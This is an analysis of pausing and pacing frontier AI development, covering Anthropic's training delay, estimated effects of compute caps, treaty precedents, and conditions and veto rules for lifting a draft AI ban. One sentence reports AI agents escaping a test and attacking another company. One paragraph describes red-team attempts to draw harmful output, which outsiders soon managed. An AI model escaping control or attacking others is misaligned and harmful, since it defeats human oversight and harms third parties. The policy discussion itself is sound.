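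A country that stops alone may gain somewhat more time than its measured lead, because its rivals would have no newer models to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less advanced methods to steal. One of its options is a temporary national pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers. The paper treats the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

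Anthropic's recent delay was much milder. In November 2026 the company postponed pretraining (the main training run) of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said it needed time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the AI Futures Project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

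Pausing a training run for six weeks can delay Anthropic by only three days because the rest of its research continues. Engineers can keep running experiments, preparing better data and doing post-training on existing models. When the run starts in January, it can use methods that weren't ready in November, which makes up most of the lost time.

Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway, and outsiders can't tell. But the estimate of two to three days doesn't measure the main purpose Amodei gave. The six weeks may be worthwhile if the weights become much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

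The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of stronger measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the compute that companies use for capabilities research, like the one in California's SB 27.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
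| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are very uncertain, use slightly different milestones, and all come from a group that wants a longer slowdown. Their ranking of the measures is still plausible, because the stronger measures affect a company's research continuously, while delaying a training run affects it once. Larsen and Dean think even the year gained by the cap would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to arrange something more durable.

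A small delay can also help negotiations. Westover argues that a company shows it is serious by making a real sacrifice now. That signal would be more convincing if an outside auditor confirmed what the company had stopped doing.

### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, writing for the 2023 debate, put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. His example was Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which the government planned for three months but which became part of a complete phase-out. He saw no way to prove that a new AI system was safe, and he thought fear of a sudden jump in capability would make officials even more reluctant to lift a ban.

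KatjaGrace (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026) sees little risk of stopping AI for too long, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. KatjaGrace also thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than this risk.

The German case shows that a rich country can give up a useful technology for a long time. But Germany had other ways to generate electricity, and a country that expected AI to make it much richer or more powerful would have a stronger reason to leave a ban. Barnett himself thought that only very intrusive global enforcement could sustain a ban for more than a few decades. So a badly designed ban may be more likely to collapse than to last forever.

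Barnett's point about proof still holds. Westover, who favours a pause, writes that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A ban that required such a case could last a very long time. But Barnett also thought in 2023 that the evidence of danger was too abstract to justify extreme measures. That view is harder to defend now that AI agents have escaped a test and attacked another company.

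Leicht (2026) makes a different objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calling it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development as conditions change. Progress could resume in a worse position if governments began a halt without deciding what they wanted to achieve during it.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for guidance in earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has served its purpose. They mostly set rules for a country that wants to leave.

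Several arms-control treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still don't recognise its withdrawal. Other agreements had a time limit. START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty to cut nuclear forces, was to last 15 years, with the option of a five-year extension.

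The closest model for an AI ban may be the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members weren't yet certain enough to commit to specific cuts in harmful emissions, so they agreed to do research and decide later. Finke would reverse the order for AI, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Countries would restrict training at once, then spend the following years working out when to relax the limits.

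### What could count as a reason to resume?

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition reflects whether the risks have fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that someone has met it. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves a country that changes its mind. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

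| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
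| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed term is easy to check, but it ends on the same date whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Companies that expected it to expire could also spend its last years preparing for a burst of development, which would add to the overhang.

Incident counts are easy to manipulate, since someone who wanted the ban to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A period without incidents would also mainly show that the permitted models were safe, while the decision is about stronger ones. A "medium" rating for accuracy therefore seems generous. A single global AI project would let its members balance safety against speed without fearing competitors. But if the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

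"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. One way to judge it is to ask a council of experts whether the risk has fallen far enough. But governments might weigh mass unemployment against an AI takeover differently from the council, or be more cautious than it is, so they may not want to sign a treaty that lets the council overrule them. Finke suggests they could instead ask the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a published list of problems.

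Even a narrow question can produce a misleading answer. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten cases. After a combined 3,000 hours, no attacker had succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the original test as its condition, the developer could have met it with a system that outsiders soon broke. Any such condition would need a period of open testing and a right to change the test when people found a way round it.

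Scher and colleagues suggest broader conditions for lifting their restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project would carry out further development cautiously.

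World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for unemployment. These conditions address the main fear more directly than an expiry date, but they would be hard to apply. Researchers would build their record on the models that the treaty permits, and a method that works on those may fail on a superintelligence. It is also unclear how many experts make a consensus. The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for scientific consensus and public support but doesn't explain how to measure either.

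### What happens if countries disagree?

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The draft treaty, by contrast, has no expiry date, so its limits would stay in place if the members disagreed.

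| | Finke's recommendation | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | Unlimited |
| Result of lasting disagreement | The agreement ends | The limits remain |
| Notice to withdraw | 4 months | 12 months |
| Duty on a country that leaves | None specified | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

This difference matters more than the wording of the conditions. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume could refuse every proposal and wait for the stop to expire. Under the draft treaty, a country that benefited from the ban could keep it going after the danger had passed. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI should prefer the draft treaty's default, while someone who shares Barnett's worry should prefer Finke's. A possible compromise is a longer first term, followed by short extensions that lapse unless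 most members renew them.

The notice periods protect against different dangers. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so if an outside country suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues worry more about a member leaving to race, so they want a year to remove its chips. Even after leaving, that country could face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. This makes the right to withdraw much less useful, so some governments might refuse to sign.

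Resuming also takes more work than stopping. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving more of it "green-lighting". Inspectors enforcing a stop mainly have to find forbidden activity, but an international body approving the next step has to judge whether a new model is safe, and its members may have to share secret methods with their rivals. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns that if countries can't keep a halt fully effective for long, they will soon need a way to approve development. That is a good reason to set up Finke's organisation when the ban begins.

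### Who may change the limits?

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's changes to the training limits. Other members could recommend amendments, but the two countries wouldn't have to adopt them. All members could attend a review conference every three years.

The director-general's emergency changes would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved them. If methods improve threefold a year, they get only about 9% better in 30 days, so the emergency power is of little use against ordinary progress. It is much more useful after a sudden discovery, when officials need to stop people from using a new method before governments have met.

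Either country can veto raising or lowering the limit, but a deadlock in effect loosens it, because the number stays the same while methods improve. At the threefold rate, if a deadlock lasted from one review conference to the next, developers could do with the same number of operations what had previously taken 27 times as many.

The drafters could correct this by letting an emergency reduction stand until both countries voted to remove it. That would give the director-general a lot of power, and neither country could dismiss the director-general alone, because the two decide by consensus. The countries might accept a narrower rule under which a reduction lasted six months if the technical body's tests had shown that models within the old limit were too capable.

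Raising a limit calls for more caution, because lowering it again won't recall weights that companies have published in the meantime. Officials could at first permit the larger training runs only for models that stay on monitored servers, then decide whether to allow publication of the weights after people have used those models for a year or two.
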